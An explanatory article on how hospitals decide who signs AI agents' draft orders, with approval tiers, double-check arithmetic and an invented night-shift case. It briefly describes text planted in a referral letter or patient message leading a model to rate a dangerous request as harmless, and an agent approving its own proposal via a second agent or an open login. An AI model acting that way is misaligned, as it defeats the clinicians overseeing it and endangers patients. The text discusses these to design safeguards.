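# Human approval of AI proposals in hospital software: who signs, when two must sign, and what no one can approve

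## Clinical decision support, hospital roles and the path from proposal to action

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, recommendations or draft orders. An order is an instruction to hospital staff, such as to give a drug, take a blood sample or send a patient home. The software usually runs inside the electronic health record, where staff read a patient's history and enter orders. For decades, it mostly produced alerts about allergies and drug interactions. Newer products, many of which run on the same language models as chatbots, can also write orders.

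Such a draft order is a proposal, meaning a specific action for one patient or ward that has no effect until someone approves it. The signer is the named, authenticated person who approves the proposal and is accountable for it. Hospitals limit who may sign for which actions, and some actions need more than one signature. An approval tier is a class of actions with the same rule about who must approve them and how many people must sign. In practically any hospital, a routine blood count and a course of chemotherapy belong to different tiers, whether a person or software wrote the draft.

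### Who may authorise what

Law, professional licensing and local policy affect who may authorise an action, so the details differ between countries and even neighbouring hospitals, but the broad division of labour is fairly stable.

A prescriber is usually a doctor, though in many places specially qualified nurses, pharmacists and physician assistants also prescribe. Prescribers sign orders for medicines, tests and procedures, and they decide whether a patient is well enough to come off a heart monitor or go home. Hospitals commonly reserve chemotherapy for prescribers with particular training, so a junior doctor covering a cancer ward overnight may be allowed to sign for an antibiotic but not for a leukaemia drug.

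After the prescriber signs a medicine order, a pharmacist checks the dose and the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs. The pharmacist verifies the order or holds it and calls the prescriber. Standing protocols often let pharmacists adjust an order, for instance by lowering the dose for a patient with failing kidneys. Outside those protocols, a pharmacist who is not also a prescriber can refuse an order but cannot write a different one.

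The bedside nurse gives the medicine. Most nurses cannot prescribe, but they can and should withhold a dose that looks wrong until someone has explained it. They can also make some treatment changes under orders a prescriber has signed in advance. For example, a protocol for heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, typically lets the nurse adjust the drip rate according to the latest blood test without a new signature each time.

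The charge nurse runs the ward for a shift, including its staffing and beds, and can decide which bed an incoming patient gets and which nurse looks after each patient. Charge nurses generally cannot decide alone that a patient no longer needs monitoring, because that is a medical judgement and in most hospitals requires a prescriber's order. A bed move that ends monitoring can therefore need decisions from two people.

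### One medication order, from draft to dose

In a hypothetical case, a patient develops a fever at nine in the evening, and the doctor on duty wants to start an intravenous antibiotic.

The doctor opens the record and selects a drug, a dose, a route and a frequency. The order is still a draft, so no nurse or pharmacist will act on it, and the doctor can change or delete it freely. Many of the software's warnings appear at this stage, such as one that the patient once reacted to penicillin.

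The doctor then signs. The order becomes active and appears in the pharmacy's queue and on the nurse's list of medicines due. The doctor can still cancel it, but other people may already have begun work on it.

Next a pharmacist verifies the order. In a well-staffed hospital, this happens before anyone prepares the drug. A pharmacist who notices the penicillin allergy, or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys, stops the order and calls the doctor.

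After the pharmacist approves the order, a technician or nurse prepares the dose, mixing the powder with fluid and labelling the bag. They can also stop the process if the box contains the wrong strength or the fluid does not suit the drug.

Finally, the nurse gives the dose after checking the bag against the order and the patient's wristband, often by scanning a barcode on each. For some drugs the hospital also requires an independent double check, in which a second person repeats the check from the source data without knowing the first person's result. Either the nurse or the patient can refuse to go ahead, and the patient may be the one to mention an allergy. Staff can stop a running drip, but they cannot take back the drug already given.

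Wards do not always follow this sequence. In an emergency, a nurse may take the drug from a ward cabinet before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, and many British wards routinely give first doses from ward stock this way. A small hospital may have no pharmacist in the building overnight. In these cases, the prescriber's signature and the nurse at the bedside may be the only human checks.

Signing turns a draft into an instruction, so people debating the approval of AI proposals focus on that step. How much the signature matters depends on what happens next. At least two more people normally handle the antibiotic after the doctor signs, whereas an appointment cancellation may involve no one else and take effect as soon as a person or program confirms it.

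### Software that warns, drafts or executes

The oldest kind of decision support only issues warnings. In KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026), Chris Harper, chief information officer of the University of Kansas Health System, describes models that scan medical records for early signs of sepsis, a fast-moving and life-threatening reaction to infection. Since 2013, the health system has used a model to catch emergencies early. When such a model flags a patient, a clinician still has to look at the patient, decide what to do and enter any order by hand. Users can dismiss most such warnings, but a hard stop blocks the action, either entirely or unless a third party overrides the stop.

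Drafting software goes further and fills in the order. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, draw the line between recommending and drafting where software starts to use other software. They reserve the term "decision support" for systems that give patient-specific advice but cannot call other programs or change the record. Such a system might advise whether an MRI scan is appropriate, but the clinician then has to turn that advice into an order, which takes time and can cause copying errors. The next level is the supervised agent, which can gather the patient's earlier results, draft the order and queue it for sign-off.

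From here on, "agent" means an AI system that can plan steps and call hospital software to prepare or carry out actions. Most of the difficulty comes from carrying out actions, where the agent would place the active order itself. Ye and colleagues limit present-day supervised agents to drafting and queueing actions, which a clinician must independently review before anything happens. But they foresee systems that carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without asking each time, under explicit policies and tight access controls.

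An agent that can save a draft order in the record may need only one more permission to submit an active one. Whether an agent drafts or executes therefore depends largely on what the hospital and its vendor allow, and less on the model's ability. This matters because agents make mistakes that a warning system cannot. Ye and colleagues report that in tests on health-record software, agents with a sound plan often go on to issue an invalid command. A failed command causes delay, but a valid command with the wrong number in it is worse, and the sign-off is the obvious place for a person to notice the error.

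### What hospitals use in 2026

Two of the main American record vendors released order-drafting tools within days of each other in February 2026. Oracle (2026) announced on 2 February that its Clinical AI Agent, which already listened to appointments and wrote up the notes, could now draft orders in the United States for laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions and follow-up appointments. Physicians review and approve the drafts. The software takes the orders that the clinician says aloud during the visit and fills in the details from the patient's order history, the physician's favourites and the organisation's preferences. A careful reviewer would look hardest at the details the software added, since the doctor may have asked for a scan without naming the version. Oracle describes the drafts as "highly accurate" but gives no error rate in its announcement.

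Epic, the largest vendor, followed two days later with AI Charting, Becker's Hospital Review reported. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026) reported that at least seven organisations were using it at launch. In that article, Epic's Corey Miller called the tool "more of a passive scribe" for now and said the company wanted it to become an active assistant during the visit. Reporters have written variously that it recommends, suggests or, in TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, "queues up" orders. Queueing an order that the doctor has just spoken aloud is clerical work, but recommending one that the doctor had not thought of is closer to medical advice and leaves the signer with more to judge.

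The Epic tool, now called Chart with Art, was live in more than 70 specialties by August, and 11 health systems had a version for bedside nurses, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Those figures cover use of the charting tool as a whole and give little indication of how many orders it drafts. Clinicians at the Ohio hospital Southwest General, for example, had generated about 81,800 notes with Oracle's software in a year, but automated order creation was still only planned there, according to an April release from Oracle (2026). Oracle's later version for inpatient nurses offers voice charting, record search and summaries, and TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* mentions no order drafting among its features. Order drafting began mainly in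 outpatient visits, where the doctor is in the room and has usually just said what should happen, whereas a doctor may not be present on a hospital ward at night.

Hospitals use AI agents much more widely for administrative work than for clinical care. Executives told Becker's Hospital Review that at Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, one agent sorted more than 150,000 IT support requests in five months, and others cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. The executives were cautious about clinical uses. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine said "we're still in the first inning" for high-stakes clinical tasks, and Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham said her organisation had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona uses agents to follow up with patients after discharge and prepare them for surgery, but has not extended them beyond the departments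 that first used them.

Surveys show the same pattern, although their numbers are hard to reconcile. Bessemer Venture Partners, an investor, and the consultancy Bain & Company polled 226 executives at hospitals and other care providers, insurers and drug companies. According to TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts* (2026), 67% reported semi- or fully autonomous agents in billing and related work and 49% in front-office operations, compared with 4% in clinical work. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness*, on research published in January 2026, found that 43% of respondents were piloting or testing agents and only 3% had any in live workflows. A few months of growth could hardly explain the gap between 3% and 67%. The two surveys had different respondents and probably defined "agent" differently. Both sets of sponsors also have a financial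 interest in the technology. The difference between office and clinical use within the Bessemer and Bain survey seems more reliable than any single percentage.

HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) uses the word "autonomous" for an agent that summarises charts for pharmacists verifying orders, and for two more that write summaries for transfer nurses and discharge planners. In all three cases, a person still makes the decision. Other agents at Advocate Health automate parts of infusion scheduling and messages to patients. Epic's chief medical officer, Jackie Gerhart, told TechTarget about a tool that comes closer to clinical execution. It reads chest X-ray reports, records any incidental finding that needs follow-up and schedules the appointment. Scheduling it is an action with a medical purpose, though a mistaken appointment is easy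 to undo.

Announcements from October 2026 suggest that vendors want to go further. The documentation company Heidi now markets its product as an "agentic execution layer" (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*), but that label alone does not establish that the software places orders. Epic is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*) and has given its agents a way to perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). None of this is evidence that a hospital lets an agent start a medicine without a clinician's signature.

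### Three proposals on a night shift

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. The agent in it is somewhat more capable than those in common use. At two in the morning, a charge nurse and three bedside nurses are working on a haematology ward, which treats leukaemia and other blood diseases. One junior doctor is covering this ward and several others, and the pharmacist and the senior haematologist are on call from home. The agent can read the records, the bed list and the treatment schedules, and within a few minutes it makes three proposals.

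- **Proposal A** is to move a stable patient to an ordinary bed. This would free a monitored bed for someone waiting in the emergency department.
- **Proposal B** is to start a heparin infusion for a patient with a new blood clot in the lung. The dose depends on body weight. At a common starting rate of 18 units per kilogram per hour, a patient of 70 kg needs 1,260 units an hour. If someone has entered the same patient's weight in pounds, as 154, and the software reads it as kilograms, the rate comes out at 2,772 units, more than twice what it should be. Too much heparin can cause serious bleeding, and too little leaves the clot free to grow.
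- **Proposal C** is to give vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, into the spinal fluid. Vincristine belongs in a vein, and by the spinal route it is usually fatal. The patient is due vincristine and also a different drug that does go into the spinal fluid, and the agent has paired the wrong drug with the route.

All three would reach the staff as drafts on a screen, possibly in the same list and with the same button beside them. There are four main views on what should happen next, and a hospital can hold more than one. The simplest is that every proposal needs one accountable signer with the right authority for that action. The second is that high-risk actions, such as the heparin infusion, should also wait for a different qualified person to approve them separately. The third is that some actions should be beyond anyone's power to approve, so that a tired doctor cannot sign for spinal vincristine.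 The fourth is that, because clinicians have limited attention, hospitals should ask them for fewer signatures as systems prove reliable, perhaps starting with bed moves like the one in Proposal A.

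## One accountable signer, matched to the action

The simplest of the four views is that every proposal with real consequences for a patient needs one named professional who has the authority to approve it and knows enough to refuse it. Someone who will have to explain a decision later has a reason to read the proposal carefully. If it goes wrong, the hospital knows whom to ask, whereas five people who each approved it without checking can all say they relied on the others. The signer needs relevant expertise because a doctor with no training in chemotherapy can approve a leukaemia drug but is unlikely to notice a wrong dose. That doctor's signature would show who is responsible but do little to protect the patient.

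### What doctors and nurses ask for

In June 2026 the House of Delegates, which makes policy for the American Medical Association (AMA), adopted several policies on AI. One tells the AMA to seek laws on autonomous and semiautonomous tools that diagnose, prescribe or manage care. These laws would require such tools to fit into a physician-led team and "be used at the direction of the treating physician", and would require developers to have auditable data on safety and efficacy (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The AMA's announcement described AI as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The policies direct the AMA's lobbying and do not bind any hospital.

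Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report, gives the delegates' reasons. Avani Patel, a doctor from Mississippi, retold another delegate's story about a program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin of 11.2 for an HbA1c result and diagnosed diabetes. HbA1c measures long-term blood sugar, and 11.2 would mean badly controlled diabetes. Haemoglobin is the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, and a level of 11.2 is at worst mild anaemia. The story is second-hand, but the mistake is the same kind as the pounds and kilograms error in Proposal B, a correct number with the wrong label. A doctor who opened the laboratory report would probably notice it.

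Leanna Knight, a resident from Rhode Island, worried that organisations would use AI mostly in underserved communities, where patients would get an algorithm instead of a doctor's examination. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, wanted further study before a vote. She also supported AI only where physicians can verify the output, and she objected to a Utah pilot in which software renews prescriptions. The delegates seem to have disagreed more about timing than about whether a physician should be in charge.

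The phrase "at the direction of" could mean that a physician signs each action, or it could include instructions a physician gave in advance, such as a heparin protocol that a nurse follows all night. Hospitals could hardly function without advance instructions, so a law that required a new signature for each action would change nursing practice as well as restrict software.

Nurses assign accountability to the person who carries out the action. *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Stokes, 2022) quotes the American Nurses Association's code of ethics, which holds nurses "accountable for their practice even in instances of system or technology failure". A nurse who gives a patient fluid on a computer's advice is therefore accountable for giving it. It would be unfair to hold nurses to that standard and also punish them for refusing the advice, so National Nurses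 United, a union, claims that nurses have a right to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge" when the decision is within their scope of practice.

The *Right to Override Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would turn much of that claim into law. Employers would have to let licensed professionals promptly override an AI output when they judge this right for the patient, and could not dismiss them, demote them or give them a worse rota for doing so. Doctors have asked for something similar. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, AMA delegates voted in November 2026 to seek liability protection for physicians who decline an AI recommendation.

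The two professions' demands are compatible for a medicine order, because the prescriber signs and the nurse can still decline to give the drug. They are harder to reconcile when deciding which tasks belong to which profession. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reported that a framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society asks physicians to define which tasks must stay with them and not pass to other practitioners. Nurses may not accept that doctors should draw that line alone. Nurses have not settled the matter among themselves either. ANA's *American Nurses Association Calls for Nurse-Led Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) lists unclear accountability among the main risks that nursing leaders identified at a meeting that April.

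### How software assigns a tier

Before anyone can sign, the software has to work out whom to ask. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a three-tier design for this in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, which is vendor guidance for agents in any industry. An agent may read data without approval. Low-risk changes need one reviewer, and higher-risk ones, such as deleting data or moving money, need stricter approval, possibly from several people.

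AWS recommends using fixed rules to sort requests by risk. A language model that has read the same material as the agent should not make the final decision, because someone could plant text in that material that leads the model to rate a dangerous request as harmless. In a hospital, that text might be in a scanned referral letter or a patient's message. The rules can depend on the type of action and on circumstances such as the time of day or a sudden burst of requests.

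Four questions are a better guide to risk on a ward than money or deleted files: how badly an error would hurt the patient, whether staff could undo it, how soon someone would notice, and how quickly the decision has to be made. Hospitals ask similar questions in failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which staff rate each way a process could fail by its severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

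A simple scheme would rate severity, irreversibility and delay in noticing an error from 0 to 3 each and add the scores. A total of 0 to 2 puts the action in tier 1, 3 to 5 in tier 2, and 6 to 9 in tier 3. Proposal A, the move out of a monitored bed, scores 2 for severity because an error could be serious, 1 for irreversibility because staff can usually move the patient back, and 2 for delay because staff might not notice the error for a while without the monitor. Its total of 5 puts it in tier 2. Proposal B, the heparin infusion, scores 3 for severity. It scores 2 for irreversibility because staff can stop the drip and give an antidote but cannot undo a bleed into the brain. It also scores 2 for delay because the first blood test of the drug's effect usually comes about six hours after the start. Its total of 7 puts it in tier 3.

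Adding ratings together can give a trivial mistake that nobody would notice the same score as a fatal one that everybody would see at once. Hospitals can correct for this by setting minimum tiers, for instance by putting every high-alert medicine (a drug especially likely to cause serious harm when used in error) in tier 3 whatever its total.

Urgency should determine how long the software waits for an answer and whom it calls next, but it is better left out of the total. A rushed heparin order is no safer than an unhurried one and, if anything, deserves more scrutiny.

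Law and licensing, rather than the score, determine which profession must sign, so even a very safe drug needs a prescriber or an order that a prescriber signed in advance. The score then helps to settle how senior the signer should be and whether one is enough. A healthcare example from AWS, which HKU SPACE's *Human-in-the-loop constructs for agentic workflows in healthcare and life sciences* reposts, checks the user's role first but divides users only into physicians and non-physicians. It denies non-physicians all access to the information it guards, including the patient's diagnoses, so it would lock out the bedside nurse on a real ward.

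The table applies the scheme to eight actions. The scores and time limits are illustrative, and each hospital's committees would have to set their own. The nursing supervisor is the senior nurse who oversees all the wards at night.

| Action | Score and tier | Signer | Time limit | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a patient between two ordinary beds | 1, tier 1 | Charge nurse | 60 minutes | The patient stays and the proposal lapses |
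| Assign a patient to a different nurse | 2, tier 1 | Charge nurse | 15 minutes | The current assignment stands and the nursing supervisor gets a message |
| Take a routine blood count | 1, tier 1 | Prescriber, or nurse under a standing order | Next scheduled blood round | The proposal goes on the list for the morning round |
| End heart monitoring and move the patient (Proposal A) | 5, tier 2 | Prescriber for the monitoring, charge nurse for the bed | 30 minutes | Monitoring continues and the nursing supervisor looks for another bed |
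| Start an antibiotic for suspected sepsis | 5, tier 2 | Prescriber | 10 minutes | The software calls the next doctor on the rota, then the emergency team |
| Send a patient home | 5, tier 2 | Prescriber responsible for the patient | 4 hours | The patient stays and the day team reviews the case |
| Start a heparin infusion (Proposal B) | 7, tier 3 | Prescriber and second signer | 15 minutes | The infusion waits and the software calls the senior doctor |
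| Give chemotherapy into a vein | 8, tier 3 | Chemotherapy-trained prescriber and second signer | Before the pharmacy starts preparing the dose | The dose waits and the specialist on call decides when to give it |

In every row, the lack of a response counts as a refusal. AWS similarly recommends that if no reviewer answers in time, the software should try other reviewers or managers, or fall back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. But a patient with sepsis can die waiting for an antibiotic, so blocking is not always as safe in a hospital as it usually is for a bank transfer.

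Slow answers to sepsis alerts may delay treatment. In a study described in AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, the median time to the first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours than when they dismissed it, confirmed it later or never dealt with it. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may answer faster when sepsis is obvious, so the prompt reply may not account for the whole difference. The finding is still a good reason to call another doctor when a sepsis proposal goes unanswered.

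### What a charge nurse can sign

A charge nurse signs for beds and assignments because they know things about the ward that no individual patient's record contains. For example, one nurse may already have two unstable patients, another may be new to the ward, and the bed by the door may suit someone who gets confused at night. The charge nurse can also sign requests for extra staff, within the hospital's limits, and can escalate by calling a doctor, the nursing supervisor or the emergency team. An agent's proposal to escalate hardly needs approval, since an unnecessary phone call does little harm.

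Many hospitals already use software for some of these decisions. The programs score acuity, meaning how much nursing a patient needs, and plan staffing from the scores. In a National Nurses United survey, half of the nurses said their employers used such algorithms, and 69% of that half said the scores did not match their own assessments (Periop Leader, 2024). The union campaigns against these tools, and a mismatch does not show that the nurse was right. Hwang, writing in the union's magazine, describes contract language that gives a registered nurse the final decision on the hours of care a patient needs. Under such a contract, a bedside nurse can insist that a patient needs their own nurse, even if the software has assigned that nurse a second patient. A charge nurse who signs the software's staffing plan would have to respect that decision.

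A charge nurse is not authorized to prescribe or to discharge a patient, regardless of seniority or how busy the night is. An agent that sends the heparin draft to the charge nurse because the doctor has not answered has sent it to the wrong person.

Protocols and standing orders, such as the one for adjusting heparin, extend what nurses can do. Each one lists which patients qualify, what the nurse may do, the dose limits and when to call a doctor. The nurse decides whether a particular patient meets the conditions. Nurses commonly replace potassium, give flu vaccines and remove urinary catheters this way. Some hospitals also let nurses end heart monitoring when a patient meets listed criteria. At those hospitals, Proposal A might not need a new signature from the doctor.

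An agent could draft actions under such a protocol for the nurse to sign if it names the protocol and shows how the patient meets each condition. Anything outside the conditions should go back to a prescriber. This arrangement still depends on accurate data. If the record contained the weight error from Proposal B, the nurse could follow the protocol correctly and still give the wrong amount.

While the charge nurse is helping to resuscitate a patient, a request about an ordinary bed should not make their phone ring. It can wait in a list and lapse at its time limit, while an urgent request goes to whoever is covering for the charge nurse.

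The charge nurse may also have a stake in the decision. The emergency department could be phoning every ten minutes for the monitored bed, which can make the current patient seem more stable than they are. A charge nurse with only three nurses on shift may instead prefer to keep the current patient, because an empty monitored bed soon fills with a new and probably sicker one. In either case, it helps that someone else decides whether the patient still needs the monitor.

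### Proposal A, from draft to signature

Suppose the proposal arrives at 2:00. The software finds an active order for heart monitoring, so it splits the request in two instead of treating it as a plain bed move, and sends the monitoring part to the junior doctor.

The screen should show the doctor why the patient went on the monitor, the heart rhythm over the past day, the latest potassium level and the current medicines, because the words "stable patient" beside a button are not enough. The medicines matter a good deal on a haematology ward because arsenic trioxide, a treatment for one type of leukaemia, can cause dangerous heart rhythms. This patient is not taking it. The doctor phones the bedside nurse, who saw the patient half an hour ago and reports no faintness or palpitations. The doctor signs at 2:12.

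The charge nurse now decides about the bed, checking whether it is clean, whether the receiving nurse can take another patient, and whether chemotherapy has left the patient so open to infection that only a single room will do. The answers are satisfactory, and the charge nurse signs at 2:18. The software checks for new abnormal results, finds none and makes the move active. If the patient's pulse had jumped at 2:15, the doctor's signature should have lapsed, because the doctor had agreed to take the patient off the monitor on the basis that the patient was stable.

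The move has two signatures, but neither signer has checked the other's work. The doctor judged the patient's heart, and the charge nurse judged the ward. A second signer for heparin, by contrast, would review the first signer's decision.

If the doctor had not answered by 2:30, the patient would have stayed on the monitor. That is safe for this patient, but perhaps not for the person waiting in the emergency department, whom the proposal doesn't mention. The nursing supervisor should therefore hear about the delay and look for a monitored bed on another ward.

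### The sepsis flag and the nurse who refused

So far the people with authority have also had the relevant knowledge. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case where they did not. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

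Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not clearing fluid properly, and he warned that the drip could fill her lungs with fluid. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

The account of the danger comes from Hart, and the hospital would not discuss the case beyond saying that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Nobody can know what the fluids would have done. Doctors disagree about how much fluid a dialysis patient with sepsis should have, so the charge nurse's instruction may have been more defensible than it sounds. But Hart had looked at the patient, while the charge nurse was relying on an alert and a protocol.

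If seniority decided who signs, the woman would have received the fluids, which counts against using seniority, at least for decisions that depend on one patient's condition. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. A senior colleague at a desk may lack the same information.

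Knowing the patient is not enough to qualify someone to sign either. Hart knew enough to refuse the fluids, but he could not prescribe the dopamine. In the same article, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, says of designing AI tools that "if the doctor and nurse disagree, believe the nurse". That would be a poor rule for signatures, since the nurse may be right about the patient's breathing and wrong about a drug interaction.

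A better rule would leave the signature with the person licensed to make the decision and let anyone who has examined the patient pause the action. A prescriber should then respond, at the bedside or by phone, within minutes. In Nevada this happened only because a doctor was within earshot. Participants in a nursing summit on AI asked for clear protocols for these conflicts between AI output and bedside assessment, according to proceedings published by Florida State University. The pause should be short because some patients with low blood pressure need fluids at once, and a nurse who objects may be mistaken.

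The case also shows a weakness in standing orders. According to Scientific American, no doctor had considered whether this woman should have fluids until Hart objected. A protocol for sepsis patients in general had replaced an individual order. If the protocol had told nurses to call a doctor before giving fluids to anyone on dialysis, Hart and the charge nurse might not have disagreed.

### Delegation, absent signers and self-approval

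Every role needs a deputy for when the signer is off shift, on a break or in surgery. The deputy must hold the licence and training that the action demands. A charge nurse can hand bed management to another experienced nurse for half an hour, but a doctor cannot hand prescribing to the charge nurse. The handover should be recorded and have an end time, and the deputy should not pass the role on again, so that it stays clear who holds it. Deputies sign in their own names, using their own logins, and answer for what they sign.

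When a deputy does not answer either, the proposal goes to someone more senior, who has more authority but often knows less about the patient's current condition. The haematologist on call from home may not have seen the patient since the afternoon, so the bedside nurse should join the call. AWS advises recording who received each request and when, when they replied, what they decided and whether the request was escalated. A hospital could also use this record to see which requests regularly go unanswered at night.

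Finance departments have long insisted that people should not approve payments they requested themselves. People who request something have usually already convinced themselves it is justified, and they may benefit from its approval. The AWS healthcare example reposted by HKU SPACE applies this rule to hospital discharge. The agent emails an approver other than the requester, and the discharge does not proceed until the approver replies.

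In ordinary prescribing, the doctor who wants the antibiotic also signs for it, and the pharmacist and nurse check the order independently. Having an agent type the order changes little. Separating the requester from the signer matters most where the requester stands to gain or where nobody downstream will check. A charge nurse who has asked the agent to find a monitored bed should not also certify that its occupant no longer needs monitoring. An agent should not approve its own proposal either, whether through a second agent or through a doctor's account that someone left open.

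A shortcut in the code can defeat the separation. In the AWS example, the code for discharging a patient skips the approval request if the session already contains an approval, without checking which patient it was for. As printed, it would apparently let a second patient go home on the first patient's approval. This is teaching code, not a hospital product, but a busy team might well copy it. It also conflicts with AWS's own general guidance, which limits each standing approval to a specific command or resource and rules out blanket approvals.

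### Reflexive approval

Critics of this view say that if every proposal goes to a person, that person will stop reading. At 20 seconds per proposal, an agent that makes 60 proposals an hour would take up 20 minutes of a clinician's time, and 20 seconds is not long enough to check a heparin dose against a patient's weight. AWS warns that sending everything to reviewers produces "rubber-stamp approvals". Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, described a related burden to Scientific American. He estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms, but bedside staff must leave patients they already know to be in danger to assess every one. Kaiser says it tests and monitors its systems rigorously.

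Supporters reply that only consequential actions need an accountable signer. Looking up a result needs no approval, and minor suggestions can lapse unreviewed. If tiering removes 45 of the 60 proposals, the same 20 minutes allow 80 seconds for each of the remaining 15. AWS also advises showing reviewers the agent's reasons, its data and the likely consequences, and checking periodically for signs of fatigue. AWS sells services for running agents, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, but this does not affect the time calculation.

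Tiering depends heavily on sorting proposals correctly. If the software files Proposal A as an ordinary bed move, the doctor never hears about it, and the charge nurse unknowingly approves the loss of the monitor. Standing approvals carry a similar risk because the person granting permission makes the judgement in advance, perhaps months before the action and with simpler cases in mind.

Giving clinicians more time per proposal also does not guarantee that they will use it to check. Whether they do is a question for the experiments on how they review AI output. Even a conscientious signer would find Proposal B hard to check, because the rate is correct for the weight on the screen and a doctor covering several wards by phone may never have seen the patient.

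## Why high-risk actions are given a second signer

Making the doctor more accountable would not correct the incorrect patient weight used to calculate the heparin dose in Proposal B. People who favour a second signer would have someone else, such as a pharmacist, calculate the dose independently before the infusion can start.

### What another person adds

Clinicians are clearly better at catching other people's errors than their own, according to *Independent Double Checks* by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that collects reports of medication errors. It says that someone who both prepares a medicine and checks it will probably see what they expect to see. A colleague doesn't have that expectation unless someone supplies it. If a nurse holds up a syringe, says it contains 5 units of insulin and asks for a check, the check is already spoiled.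 This is a primed check, in which the second person knows the first person's answer before starting.

A second signer is also more useful when an action can't be undone. Staff can cancel a mistaken order for a blood test, but blood of the wrong group can start to harm a patient within minutes. The Joint Commission's *Blood Transfusion Errors* (1999), an alert from the main body that accredits American hospitals, covered 12 cases. Ten of the patients died, and 11 of the cases were reactions in which red blood cells break down. Hospitals tend to report their worst cases, so the figures are a poor guide to how often such errors kill, but they show why the check has to come before the transfusion starts.

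Requiring a second signer also greatly limits what one dishonest person can do, such as someone who wants to steal opioids or has found a colleague's computer unlocked. *Separation of Duties*, the Missouri Office of Administration's guideline for state agencies, is based on the idea that two people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone. *Dual Authorization*, from myctrl.tools, reproduces a federal security control that suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion even harder, but rotation is difficult on a ward where the same few people work most nights.

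A second signer may deter theft by knowing what is happening and being able to object, but to catch an error such as a wrong heparin dose, they have to calculate the dose themselves.

### The arithmetic of two misses

Suppose one signer misses a given error with probability m1 and the other with probability m2. If they work independently, both miss it with probability m1·m2. If m1 and m2 are both 0.10, adding the second signer cuts the errors that get through from one in ten to one in a hundred.

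ISMP similarly cites studies in which checkers found up to 95% of errors, and calculates that such a check would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. Patient Safety Solutions' *What is the Evidence on Double Checks?* (2012), a column for hospital safety staff, quotes a Canadian version in which the rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, but puts the reduction reported in the literature nearer 30%. One possible reason for the gap is that these calculations leave out errors that are hard for everyone to see.

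A fuller formula allows for them:

P(both miss) = m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two signers' misses. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The table gives the results when each signer alone misses one error in ten.

| Correlation (ρ) | Probability that both miss | Errors that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
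| 0 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.0325 | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 100 |

If the correlation between the two signers' misses is 0.5, the second signer still catches 90% of all errors but misses 55% of those the first signer missed, which are the only ones that needed a second signer. At a correlation of 1, the second signer catches none of the errors the first missed, so the hospital pays for a second person without becoming any safer.

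A second signer's independence can matter more than their skill. If a signer who misses 10% of errors is paired with a less experienced one who misses 30% but works independently, the pair misses 3%. That is better than the 5.5% missed by two signers who each miss 10% but tend to miss the same errors.

It also helps if the signers are good at different things. Suppose half of all errors are in the choice of drug and half are in the dose. If a doctor catches every drug error but misses a fifth of the dose errors, and a pharmacist does the reverse, each misses 10% of all errors but together they miss none. Real clinicians' strengths do not divide so neatly, but such differences are a reason to pair a doctor with a pharmacist instead of another doctor.

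The formula also shows that adding a second signer can let more errors through. Each signer may relax because the other is there, which ISMP lists among the common causes of failed checks. If each becomes careless enough to miss 25% of errors, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, about 16% of errors get past both, compared with 10% for one careful signer.

These values are illustrative. A hospital could estimate its own by planting errors in a training system and counting how often each signer misses them and how often both miss the same one.

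### Proposal B and the weight record

Suppose the patient in Proposal B weighs 176 pounds, or just under 80 kg, a little more than in the earlier example. The emergency department recorded the weight in pounds, but the agent read it as 176 kg. At 18 units per kilogram per hour, the agent proposes 176 × 18 = 3,168 units an hour instead of the correct rate of about 1,440.

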